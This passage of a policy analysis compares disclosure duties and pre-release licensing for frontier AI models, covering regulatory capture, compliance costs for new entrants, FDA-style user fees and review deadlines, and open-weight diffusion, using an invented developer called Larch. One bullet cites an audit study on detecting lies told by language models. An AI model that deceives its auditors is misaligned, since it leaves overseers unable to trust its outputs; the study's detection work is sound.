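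AI policy is hard to judge by Carpenter and Moss's test because people disagree about what the public interest is. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the aims of statutes Congress has passed, but Congress has not passed a statute on frontier models.

The evidence of action and intent is stronger in Europe. Interviewees described companies pressing for a broad open-source exemption from the EU AI Act and for a higher compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. To prove capture, one would also have to show that this pressure changed the law and that the change harmed the public. In the United States, developers had a motive to want a voluntary White House review, and officials briefed them on the plan, but neither fact shows that developers caused the switch from mandatory to voluntary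 review.

Companies put great effort into lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, report that a new political fund, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, among others, has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. They also coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they classify as mechanisms of capture, most often attempts to shape public debate or to get around existing laws. They call the situation an emergency, but say their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

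If companies were overwhelming officials with technical information, their formal comments on proposed rules should contain signs of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this with 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Businesses were also no more likely than other organizations to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow capture. But a company that can meet officials in private may not need to put its best evidence in a public comment.

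### What support for licensing shows

Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, which Stigler's theory would readily explain as an attempt by OpenAI to shut out competitors. Wei and colleagues point out that some of the companies and investors who warned of capture had their own interest in avoiding regulation.

The interviewees gave several reasons why a developer might support regulation. It may believe that regulation is necessary for safety, or see a political advantage in supporting it while a competitor is doing something unpopular. It may also want the law to require what it already does, so that rivals have to spend money to catch up. Some companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

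A developer's public support for licensing is therefore weak evidence of good or bad intentions. The leading developers also disagree about whether the government should be able to block a deployment. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would not give the government's evaluator a veto. Eight days later, according to Khan, Anthropic proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

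The terms a developer asks for are better evidence of its motives than whether it supports licensing. A licensing rule that exempted every model already on sale would favor established companies much more than one that covered those models too. Opposing licensing doesn't prove that a company is acting in the public interest, because a company that defeats a useful rule also gains at the public's expense.

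### Where each instrument is open to pressure

| Who applies pressure | Approval gate | Disclosure-only duty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Asks for approval or an easier test | Chooses the study's scope, wording and consultants |
| An established rival | Asks for tests that newcomers will struggle to pass | Asks for expensive studies, or sues over a newcomer's report |
| Politicians | Press for a refusal or a quick approval | Have less leverage, because no official decides on release |
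| Groups whose work AI threatens | Ask for conditions that protect their jobs | Sue to delay a release and bargain for concessions |

AI could threaten powerful groups, which might then put pressure on the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that capture by AI developers is not the only danger for a central regulator, and lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the interests that AI could challenge. Doctors, for example, could ask an agency to refuse any model that gives medical advice, and present this as a safety measure.

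Requiring permission before release concentrates the pressure on one valuable decision. If Larch, the fictional developer, needed approval to sell access to its model in April, it would have a strong reason to hire the reviewer's former colleagues. But the decision would also have a date and a responsible official, which would make it easier for journalists and judges to scrutinize. Developers can influence the choice of tests with less publicity. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence by the most technically capable party it deals with. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop some of its test methods with the companies it evaluates.

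With disclosure, the developer makes most of the choices. Khan notes that under the blueprint, a developer would write its own safety framework and report, and decide what to leave out as sensitive. The annual audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes over redactions. Larch could also hire consultants to write its study, and consultants who hope for another contract have a reason to avoid alarming conclusions.

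If judges can suspend a release over a faulty study, a supplier in a pay dispute with Larch could sue over a chapter missing from the study, then drop the case in return for a better contract. Congress removed most of this leverage from NEPA in December 2026, and an AI law that copied the new version would give plaintiffs little of it.

Requiring published impact statements instead of permission would not free developers from political pressure. Londoño argues that an administration needs only one legal tool to retaliate against an AI company, and mentions export controls and the power to designate a company a supply-chain risk. Those powers would remain even if Congress never required permission before release.

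### An industry-funded referee

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new reviewer modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Its member firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

Hassabis wants a US-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. The industry would fund the body, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarizes an Axios interview. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* later suggested that the industry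 and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes this body as also modeled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator.

FINRA has power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result could leave. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and that statute made it binding only later.

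The comparison with brokers is weaker on independence. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can discipline one without risking much of its income. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, and each might supply a large part of an AI body's budget and many of its experts, so the body would find it hard to offend any of them. A power to slow the whole industry could prevent a dangerous race between companies, but the leading companies could also use it to limit competition, as Stigler predicted. Government supervisors would need enough expertise of their own to tell which was happening.

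### Remedies

Published reasons would let outsiders compare how a reviewer treated Larch and its rivals, and would help anyone trying to prove capture. But officials can give reasons without having taken the arguments seriously. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Its author thinks that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want organizations to record each important decision before acting on it, including who challenged it and how the organization responded. An AI agency could publish a summary of this record and keep the dangerous technical details confidential.

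A right of appeal protects developers from politically motivated refusals. The unpublished White House framework is not known to offer one. But if only developers can appeal, judges will review only refusals, which gives the agency a reason to approve. Congress could create a public advocate with the right to appeal approvals. Moss and Carpenter report that official consumer representatives can counterbalance industry when they have expertise and a clear purpose.

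Fixed terms protect reviewers mainly from political pressure, and only if the president can't dismiss them early. Since 2010 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. A fixed term does little to stop a reviewer from hoping for a job at Larch afterwards.

Limits on the revolving door could, for example, bar reviewers from working for a developer for two years after they leave the agency. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who became involved with the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act. They disagreed about how serious the revolving door problem was in general. One compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, because so few credible experts work outside the industry. A strict ban could keep those experts out of government and make the agency more dependent on companies for information.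 McCarty suggests building careers in which specialists can advance without joining the regulated industry.

Several reviewers are harder to capture than one because, as the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued, dividing information among regulators hinders collusion with companies. But McCarty's work suggests that dividing a small supply of experts could leave each regulator less able to check what companies tell it. Developers must also not choose their own reviewer, or they may pick the most lenient, as some banks have done with their regulators. Because so few people can test a frontier model, it may be better for one agency to run the tests and a second to audit a random sample of its approvals and refusals.

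## What each instrument costs new entrants

A rule protects established developers, whether or not they asked for it, whenever small companies find it harder to meet than large ones do. Three burdens can fall harder on small companies: the spending needed to comply, the money used up while waiting for permission, and uncertainty about what will satisfy the reviewer. A duty only to disclose mainly imposes the first, while an approval requirement imposes all three. Guha and colleagues therefore expect licensing to harm competition more than disclosure or registration would.

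### The three costs in figures

Suppose, using invented figures, that compliance costs every frontier developer $30 million a year. Larch, the fictional developer, would spend 30 percent of its $100 million annual revenue on compliance, while a rival with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.15 percent. The burden is uneven because much of the work is the same for a developer of any size. Testing a model for hacking ability, for example, takes about as long whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

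Larch also spends $40 million a month, mostly on staff and computing power, and has $400 million in the bank. If an agency takes 60 days to review its model, Larch spends about $80 million, a fifth of its savings, before it can start selling. Some of that spending is still useful, because the engineers can start on the next model. The rival may lose more money, because its new model would have earned more, but it can fund itself from sales of its older models.

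Suppose there is a one in four chance that the agency will ask for more tests, which take another four months. On average this adds one month, or $40 million. But Larch will wait either two months or six, and six would cost $240 million, more than half of what it has. Investors may therefore refuse to back Larch even if its model is safe and would probably pass. A developer that submits ten models a year can plan for two or three to be delayed. The secrecy of the White House framework adds to the uncertainty for small developers that were not briefed on it.

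### Waiting times for medical devices

Medical devices offer some of the best evidence on uncertainty. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, studied 847 approved high-risk devices submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (about 34 percent) longer in review than the next one submitted after its approval. Stern estimated that tying up money for those extra months added at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a device to market. Later drugs for a disease, by contrast, waited slightly longer than earlier ones.

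Stern found little evidence that the delay comes from reviewers needing time to understand a new technology. The FDA sometimes gives a modified version of a familiar device, such as a pacemaker or stent, its own product code. Among heart devices, approval took five to seven months longer for the first one under a new code, even when reviewers already knew the technology. Whether the technology was new made no detectable difference.

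After the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would judge the evidence, approval times fell by about six months compared with similar devices that had no guidance. This estimate is based on only four guidance documents and 15 later applications, and the FDA may have written guidance first for the device types that were easiest to assess.

Small private companies made up 7 to 17 percent of the pioneers and 14 to 23 percent of the followers, depending on how Stern defined them. The difference is statistically weak, though the published version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), also concludes that small firms are less likely to go first.

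In AI, the leading developers would usually be the first to submit a model with a new ability, so they would wait longest, and entrants could follow the precedent they set. A startup with an unusual design would face the same long wait with much less money. Castro fears that under pre-approval, AI companies would compete less on technical merit and more on regulatory positioning. Stern's results suggest that an agency could reduce the advantage of such positioning by publishing its criteria early, without lowering its standards.

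*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studies the effects of the FDA moving some established device types, such as soft contact lenses, from full premarket approval to the easier 510(k) route. An older survey of mostly young companies put the average cost at $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for 510(k). After the change, entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose 600 percent relative to comparable device types. Small companies with little regulatory experience increased their innovation the most, and serious adverse events did not rise significantly.

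The absolute numbers are less dramatic. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, summarizes an earlier version of that paper in which the flow of new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5, with roughly 30 percent coming from new entrants. Fiedler also calls the safety results for these devices somewhat noisy.

Rogers also looked at simpler devices for which the FDA dropped the 510(k) requirement, so that manufacturers generally only had to register their facilities. Of these cases, this is the closest to removing a permission requirement. Entry by new firms rose 72 percent, and serious adverse events fell. Rogers attributes the fall partly to liability, because manufacturers could no longer defend themselves by pointing to FDA clearance. But the FDA had years of experience with all these products, so the study provides little evidence about waiving review for a new frontier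 model, whose faults nobody has had time to find.

### European privacy law and new firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, requires companies to protect personal data and limits how they can use it, but lets them launch products without prior approval. Its effects show that a law can deter entrants even without an approval requirement.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would probably have found users. In a survey of 650 German app developers, 85 percent named administrative burdens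 as a challenge, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares funding for European and American startups before and after the law. The number of European deals led by US investors fell by about 21 percent relative to deals for American startups, and the effect was stronger for new ventures. Deals led by European investors fell by 13 percent, but that result was not statistically significant. Jia and colleagues point to uncertainty about which products complied, since courts had yet to test many of the law's principles. Some large platforms that startups depended on announced their own approach to compliance only around the day the law took effect.

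Large companies seem to have coped better than small ones. A 2022 draft paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, found that small technology companies' profits fell almost twice as much, in percentage terms, as those of the average company exposed to the law, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The published version, by Frey and Presidente (2024), puts the fall in technology firms' profits at 2.1 percent.

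All these estimates are uncertain because the GDPR applies to any company with European users, which leaves few unaffected companies for comparison. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson 2023) makes this point and concludes that studies have "largely—though not universally" found harm to firms. The GDPR also reduced revenue from targeted advertising, which a duty to publish a safety report would not do. An AI disclosure law with clear requirements would therefore probably deter far fewer entrants than the GDPR did.

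### What AI laws cost

Estimates of the cost of complying with AI laws are few and rough. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company supplying AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the required quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The EU places different duties on frontier models.

In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several AI models to estimate the work that New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, would require. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the higher figure comes to $560,000, or about 0.6 percent of Larch's revenue. AI models' guesses are weak evidence, and legislators later changed the bill. Still, the estimates suggest that a disclosure law can cost a small developer far less than the $30 million in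 the example. The cost would be much higher if the law also required new tests, as a full impact statement or an approval gate probably would.

### Exemptions by size

Legislators can reduce the burden on entrants by exempting small companies from some or all of the duties. Demirer, who co-wrote a GDPR study, suggested this for privacy laws in an MIT Sloan article. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, take this approach to AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* gives the bill's thresholds.

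| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties apply to | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| "Large" developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
| "Very large" developer | No such category | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending |

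The bill's publishing duties are much like SB 53's, but it would add others for large and very large developers, including audits.

Larch's revenue of $100 million is well below California's threshold for a large developer, but it could still count as large under the FRONTIER Act. It spends $40 million a month, or $1.44 billion over 36 months, and would qualify if at least $1 billion of that went on AI development. An established software company with $600 million in revenue and $300 million of AI spending would be large in California but not under the bill. Spending is probably the better guide to how advanced a company's models are, while revenue better reflects whether it can afford to comply.

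Supporters of licensing can reply that such exemptions solve the problem of entry, but that depends partly on what the law exempts companies from. If small applicants only get a fee waiver, they still have to wait and do not know what the reviewer will accept. Exempting them from review altogether removes the fee, the wait and the uncertainty, but also the protection that review provides.

A model that is cheap to train could still be dangerous. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. V3 competed with leading American models, but its training used only about a thirtieth of the computation that would bring it under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. If a developer with a similar budget trained a model that was very good at hacking, neither would require even a report, though the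 harm to victims would be the same as if a giant company had built it. Guha and colleagues objected similarly to the Graham and Warren bill, which would license only the largest platforms, noting how little known OpenAI was before it released ChatGPT.

The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising the thresholds would help entrants if computation becomes cheaper and many harmless models exceed them, but it wouldn't help if small models become more dangerous. Legislators could instead require a short screening test for a wider group of models and reserve the full duties for those that show dangerous abilities. Larch would then pay for a full review because of what its model can do, regardless of its revenue.

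Exemptions can also give a company a reason to stay small. In France, where many extra labor rules apply from 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just below that number. Suppose passing $500 million in revenue would cost Larch the full $30 million a year, and it earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. It would need another $150 million of sales to cover the new cost. If passing the threshold cost $500,000, another $2.5 million would be enough, and Larch would have little reason to hold back. Avoidance is therefore a bigger problem for expensive duties, and phasing them in would reduce it.

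A developer may find it easier to stay below a regulatory threshold by adjusting its product than by adjusting its revenue. Guha and colleagues describe how Nvidia responded to US export controls on powerful chips by designing slower ones that fell below the limit. An AI developer could similarly stop training just short of 10^26 operations. The threshold would have done some good if the resulting model was less dangerous, but if the developer reached the same ability by a more efficient method, the model would escape the law with no gain in safety.

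### Do training costs already keep entrants out?

Some people think regulation adds little to the barriers that entrants already face. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A company that can raise $1 billion for a training run can probably find another $30 million for compliance.

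As training gets more expensive, a fixed compliance cost of $30 million becomes a smaller share of a developer's budget, so the burden of a disclosure law at the frontier looks small. The burden of delay doesn't shrink in the same way, because a 60-day wait still uses up about a sixth of a year's spending. An entrant that has borrowed or raised $1 billion also has more to lose if the reviewer asks for something unexpected. High training costs therefore make a slow or unpredictable approval process more of a barrier.

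The argument also doesn't cover companies that don't train a model from scratch. A startup can retrain an open-weight model for a few million dollars or less. If a law treated the result as a new frontier model, a $30 million compliance bill could be several times the cost of the retraining, and regulation would be the main barrier to entry.

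## Fees, deadlines and staff for a licensing agency

Larch, the fictional developer, would lose less money under an approval requirement if the agency had enough reviewers to decide quickly. In the 1980s and early 1990s the FDA did not have enough, and drug companies often waited more than two years for an answer. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to hire reviewers with the money and decide most applications by set dates.

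### What drug companies pay for

In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to apply for approval of a drug that needs clinical data, or half that if the drug needs none, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The company also pays $416,857 a year for each product already approved. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* explains that the agency pools the money, so a company's fee does not pay for the review of its own drug.

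The FDA aims to collect 80 percent of the total from the annual fees, which vary less than the number of applications. According to its *Financial Report to Congress*, application fees in 2024 were 25 percent below the estimate, but annual fees were 6 percent above theirs, so the total was almost exactly on target.

Fees covered 7 percent of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews in 1993 and 77 percent in 2025, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) notes that Congress meant the fees to supplement taxpayers' money, not replace it. The FDA may therefore collect them only if its spending from general taxation stays above a minimum, which was $288 million in 2025. Critics worry that dependence on fees could make the agency's scientists less impartial.

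The FDA promises to act on 90 percent of standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months, and on 90 percent of priority applications within six. These periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency met the deadline for 38 of the 40 priority applications it received in 2024, and for 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due. A refusal counts as meeting the deadline, since the FDA promises only a decision.

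The FDA waives the application fee for a small business's first drug. In 2025 it granted ten of these waivers and collected the equivalent of 68 full fees. Most of the other applications without a fee were for rare diseases.

Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the FDA's median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Hiring more reviewers probably explains much of the change. A 2003 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that approval times depended more on the size of the agency's staff than on whether fees or taxes funded it.

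### The talks on renewal

PDUFA expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal the FDA negotiates its promises with the industry, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, counts 127 negotiating sessions for the current renewal. The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027.

The proposed agreement mostly keeps the existing review goals, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a new option for when inspectors find faults in a factory late in the review. The FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months, while the company responds, instead of having to refuse the drug. Separate fee changes would halve the application fee for companies that run an early trial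 in the United States and limit the small-business waiver to American companies.

BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported in April that the government had wanted to charge companies $10 million for running their first human trials abroad, and that industry negotiators appeared to have replaced this charge with a $2 million fee cut for running them at home. Companies that pay most of an agency's costs can evidently bargain over what its fees reward or penalize, as well as how much they pay. An AI agency would negotiate with perhaps five frontier developers, which would agree on a common position more easily than hundreds of drug companies do.

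### Do deadlines make approvals less safe?

A reviewer with a deadline may approve a drug before resolving every doubt. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for signs of this by comparing drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a PDUFA deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many in each group the makers later withdrew for safety reasons or had to label with a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

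Of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 percent had one of these problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. At the lower rate, about 3 of the 97 would have had problems instead of 14. Carpenter cautioned that nobody could show that two more months would have changed the outcome for any particular drug.

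The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the study, fewer than a third were approved then, so the two sides were apparently classifying drugs differently. The FDA's own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. In July 2008, Carpenter's team published a revised analysis that still found the link, KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported.

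Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study for the agency.

Only 21 drugs in the 2008 data had a serious problem, so moving a few from one group to the other would change the result considerably. The drugs approved just before the deadline may also have been harder cases, which would have had more problems under any schedule. Economists who controlled for how novel each drug was, and how early it reached the American market, found no link between the length of a review and later harm to patients. Speed alone therefore does not seem to be the cause, and any danger probably lies in the last weeks before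 a deadline.

Patients also gain from faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access under PDUFA had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew at 56,000 years at most. But they calculated the gain by converting economic benefits into years of life, not by counting patients, and their estimate of the loss leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning.

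Carpenter's team argued, in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, that the FDA could review drugs just as efficiently, and with less risk, by relying more on staffing and less on deadlines.

### The nuclear regulator's hourly bill

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges applicants for the time its staff spend on their case, at a standard rate of $318 an hour in 2025. At that rate, a 5,000-hour review costs about $1.6 million and a 15,000-hour review about $4.8 million, and the applicant may not know in advance how long the review will take. A company with an unfamiliar design is likely to pay more because the staff have more to work out.

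Congress reduced this burden in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, and since October 2025 applicants with advanced reactor designs have paid $148 an hour. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set fixed deadlines, including no more than 18 months for a decision on building and operating a new reactor. He also ordered it to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can recover, so that it would have to pay for further work itself.

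Hourly billing seems fair because each applicant pays for the work its application requires. But a cap on those fees leaves the agency with no fee income for the extra work that difficult cases need. An AI agency that found something alarming in the last week of a four-week review would have to either investigate it at its own expense or leave it uninvestigated.

### What $100 million would buy

CAISI is the body most likely to review frontier models in the United States. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, calls that too little to assess models systematically, and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act, a House proposal, also gave the $100 million figure.

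The FDA spends about $341,000 a year, including overheads, for each full-time employee in drug review. At that rate, CAISI's budget would pay for 44 people and a $100 million budget would pay for 293, with nothing left for computing. If the agency had $100 million and hired 120 people at a full cost of $400,000 each, it would spend $48 million on staff and have $52 million left for computing power, secure buildings and outside experts.

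Nobody knows the right split, partly because it depends on what reviewers are looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them different amounts of three resources: access to a model's internal calculations, the model's answers to questions, and computing capacity.

- To measure whether a model treated two groups of people differently, more questions and more computing helped more than access did.
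- To catch a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access was decisive.
- To detect lies by a language model, a little internal access gave most of the benefit. For kinds of lie the auditor had not seen before, extra access did not always help, but extra computing did.

The audited systems were simple classifiers and four language models much smaller than the leading ones, so the results can't be converted into dollar amounts. They suggest that an agency can sometimes make up for limited access by spending more, but not when it suspects the developer of manipulating the evidence. Congress would have to give the agency the power to look inside a model as well as a budget. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face lacked that power and could not question the main model involved.

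Hiring would be difficult even with enough money. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, and a developer may offer an experienced researcher several times that. A 2016 law lets the FDA pay some scientists up to $400,000, and an AI agency would need at least the same freedom. The agency could also borrow specialists from universities for a year or two, which would bring in current expertise but leave it constantly training newcomers.

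Fees do not guarantee staff, as the FDA's experience shows. In 2025 its main drug center filled one of the four new reviewer posts that a fee adjustment was meant to support, while unspent fees in the fee program rose from $297 million to $414 million. The government also eliminated 3,500 FDA positions that year, nearly a fifth of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025).

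### Dividing the bill among five developers

Suppose Congress wants developers to pay the whole $100 million. Four large developers submit four models a year each, and Larch submits one. Two of the large developers each spend $3 billion a year on training, the other two spend $2 billion and $1.9 billion, and Larch spends $100 million. All these figures are invented.

| Formula | Each large developer pays | Larch pays |
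|---|---|---|
| Equal annual fee | $20 million | $20 million |
| Equal fee per model | $23.5 million | $5.9 million |
| Annual fee by company size | $24.4 million | $2.4 million |
| 1 percent of training cost | $19 million to $30 million | $1 million |
| General taxation | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

The equal annual fee is the simplest, but it would take a fifth of Larch's $100 million revenue. A fee per model is fairer to a company that releases little, but developers could save money by combining several small updates into one large one, which is harder to review. The agency's income would also fall in any year with few releases.

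A charge on training cost suits Larch best. But developers keep their costs secret and could move some spending into other accounts, so officials might do better to charge by the number of operations used in training, which the law already requires developers to estimate. Two companies would also supply 60 percent of the agency's income. If either stopped training large models, the agency would have to cut staff or raise everyone else's fees.

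The size-based row copies the FDA's annual fees for generic drug makers. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists them as $1.93 million for a large company, $771,000 for a medium one and $193,000 for a small one. A company's size is easier to check than its training costs, and Larch would know its bill a year ahead.

Funding the agency through taxes would cost each American about 30 cents a year. There is a good case for this, because a dangerous model might harm many people who never use it, and the agency would depend less on the companies it judges. But Congress can cut the money in any budget, or fail to pass a budget on time. An agency that has saved some of its fees can use them to keep reviewers working through a funding gap.

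A mixture of taxes and fees would probably work best. Taxes could pay for a permanent core of staff and equipment, with a legal minimum like PDUFA's, and annual fees based on size could pay for the rest. Congress could set the review goals after hearing from developers, instead of leaving the agency to negotiate them with the companies that pay the fees.

The speed of the review matters more to Larch than the fee formula. Even the fee per model equals only four or five days of its spending, far less than a 60-day wait would cost. Like the drug companies in 1992, Larch would gain by paying a higher fee if that led to a faster decision.

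### When the deadline passes

In this example, five developers that release models every few months would produce about 17 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, an average of one or two would be under way at any time. But developers often time their releases to respond to a rival's. Fable 5 and the preview of GPT-5.6 came out less than three weeks apart. An agency staffed for the average workload would fall behind when several important models arrived together, so it needs some spare capacity.

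The licensing agency would still miss some deadlines, and the law should specify what happens then. Under the FDA's rule, a product stays blocked while a decision is late. Applied to AI, this rule would protect the public from models the agency hasn't finished checking, but it would also let the agency stall indefinitely without having to defend a refusal.

If applications were approved automatically when the agency missed its deadline, the permission requirement would become a waiting period, and the public would bear the consequences of delay instead of the developer. OpenAI's blueprint is similar on this point. A developer could exploit automatic approval by delivering thousands of pages of new test results two days before the deadline.

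Congress could penalize the agency by making it refund the fee. The refund would mean little to Larch but would take money from an agency already short of staff. It would also give managers a reason to rush the last few days of a review, which is when Carpenter's team suspected mistakes happen.

A better rule might depend on whether the developer can undo the release. If the agency missed its deadline, Larch could offer the model through its own servers to a limited group of customers, because it could cut off their access later. Larch would have to wait for a decision, however late, before releasing the weights openly. The agency could claim one short extension, perhaps two weeks, if it published its reasons, and the review period would restart if Larch submitted major new evidence. After that, a named senior official would have to approve the model or refuse it in writing, and Larch could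 appeal.

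## Whether a gate holds when open weights and foreign developers are outside it

A rule that requires permission before release binds only the companies an agency can reach. Suppose that in April the agency refuses to let Larch, the fictional developer, publish a model's weights because the model is so good at finding security holes. In August, a foreign company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Attackers get the ability four months late, but Larch's customers have gone without its product and may have switched to the foreign one.

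The diffusion objection to licensing is that refusing to permit one model prevents little harm if people will soon be able to download a similar capability or buy it from abroad. The objection holds even if reviewers correctly judge the model dangerous, because it concerns only whether refusing permission prevents the harm.

### The share of harm that would happen anyway

Let r be the share of a refused model's harm that would happen anyway, through substitutes. The earlier inequality then becomes

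p(s − q)(1 − r)H > D + (1 − p)fB

With the invented figures used before, the gate's advantage over disclosure was $400 million per model and its extra cost was $378 million. If r is one half, the advantage drops to $200 million, which is less than the extra cost. The extra cost exceeds the advantage once r passes 5.5 percent.

If a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of harm instead of $50 billion, the gate's advantage starts at $8 billion, and the gate is still worthwhile when r is 95 percent. The objection is therefore much stronger against a licence meant to reduce ordinary cybercrime than against one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

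The formula understates the case for the gate in one respect. Customers can use a substitute just as attackers can, so the cost of delay and refusal should shrink too. If the foreign model replaced half of the harm and half of the lost benefit, the gate would prevent $200 million in harm and forgo $189 million in benefit, still a slight net gain.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best available evidence on r is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model's score on an index of general ability with the date a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

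The lag has not shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate.

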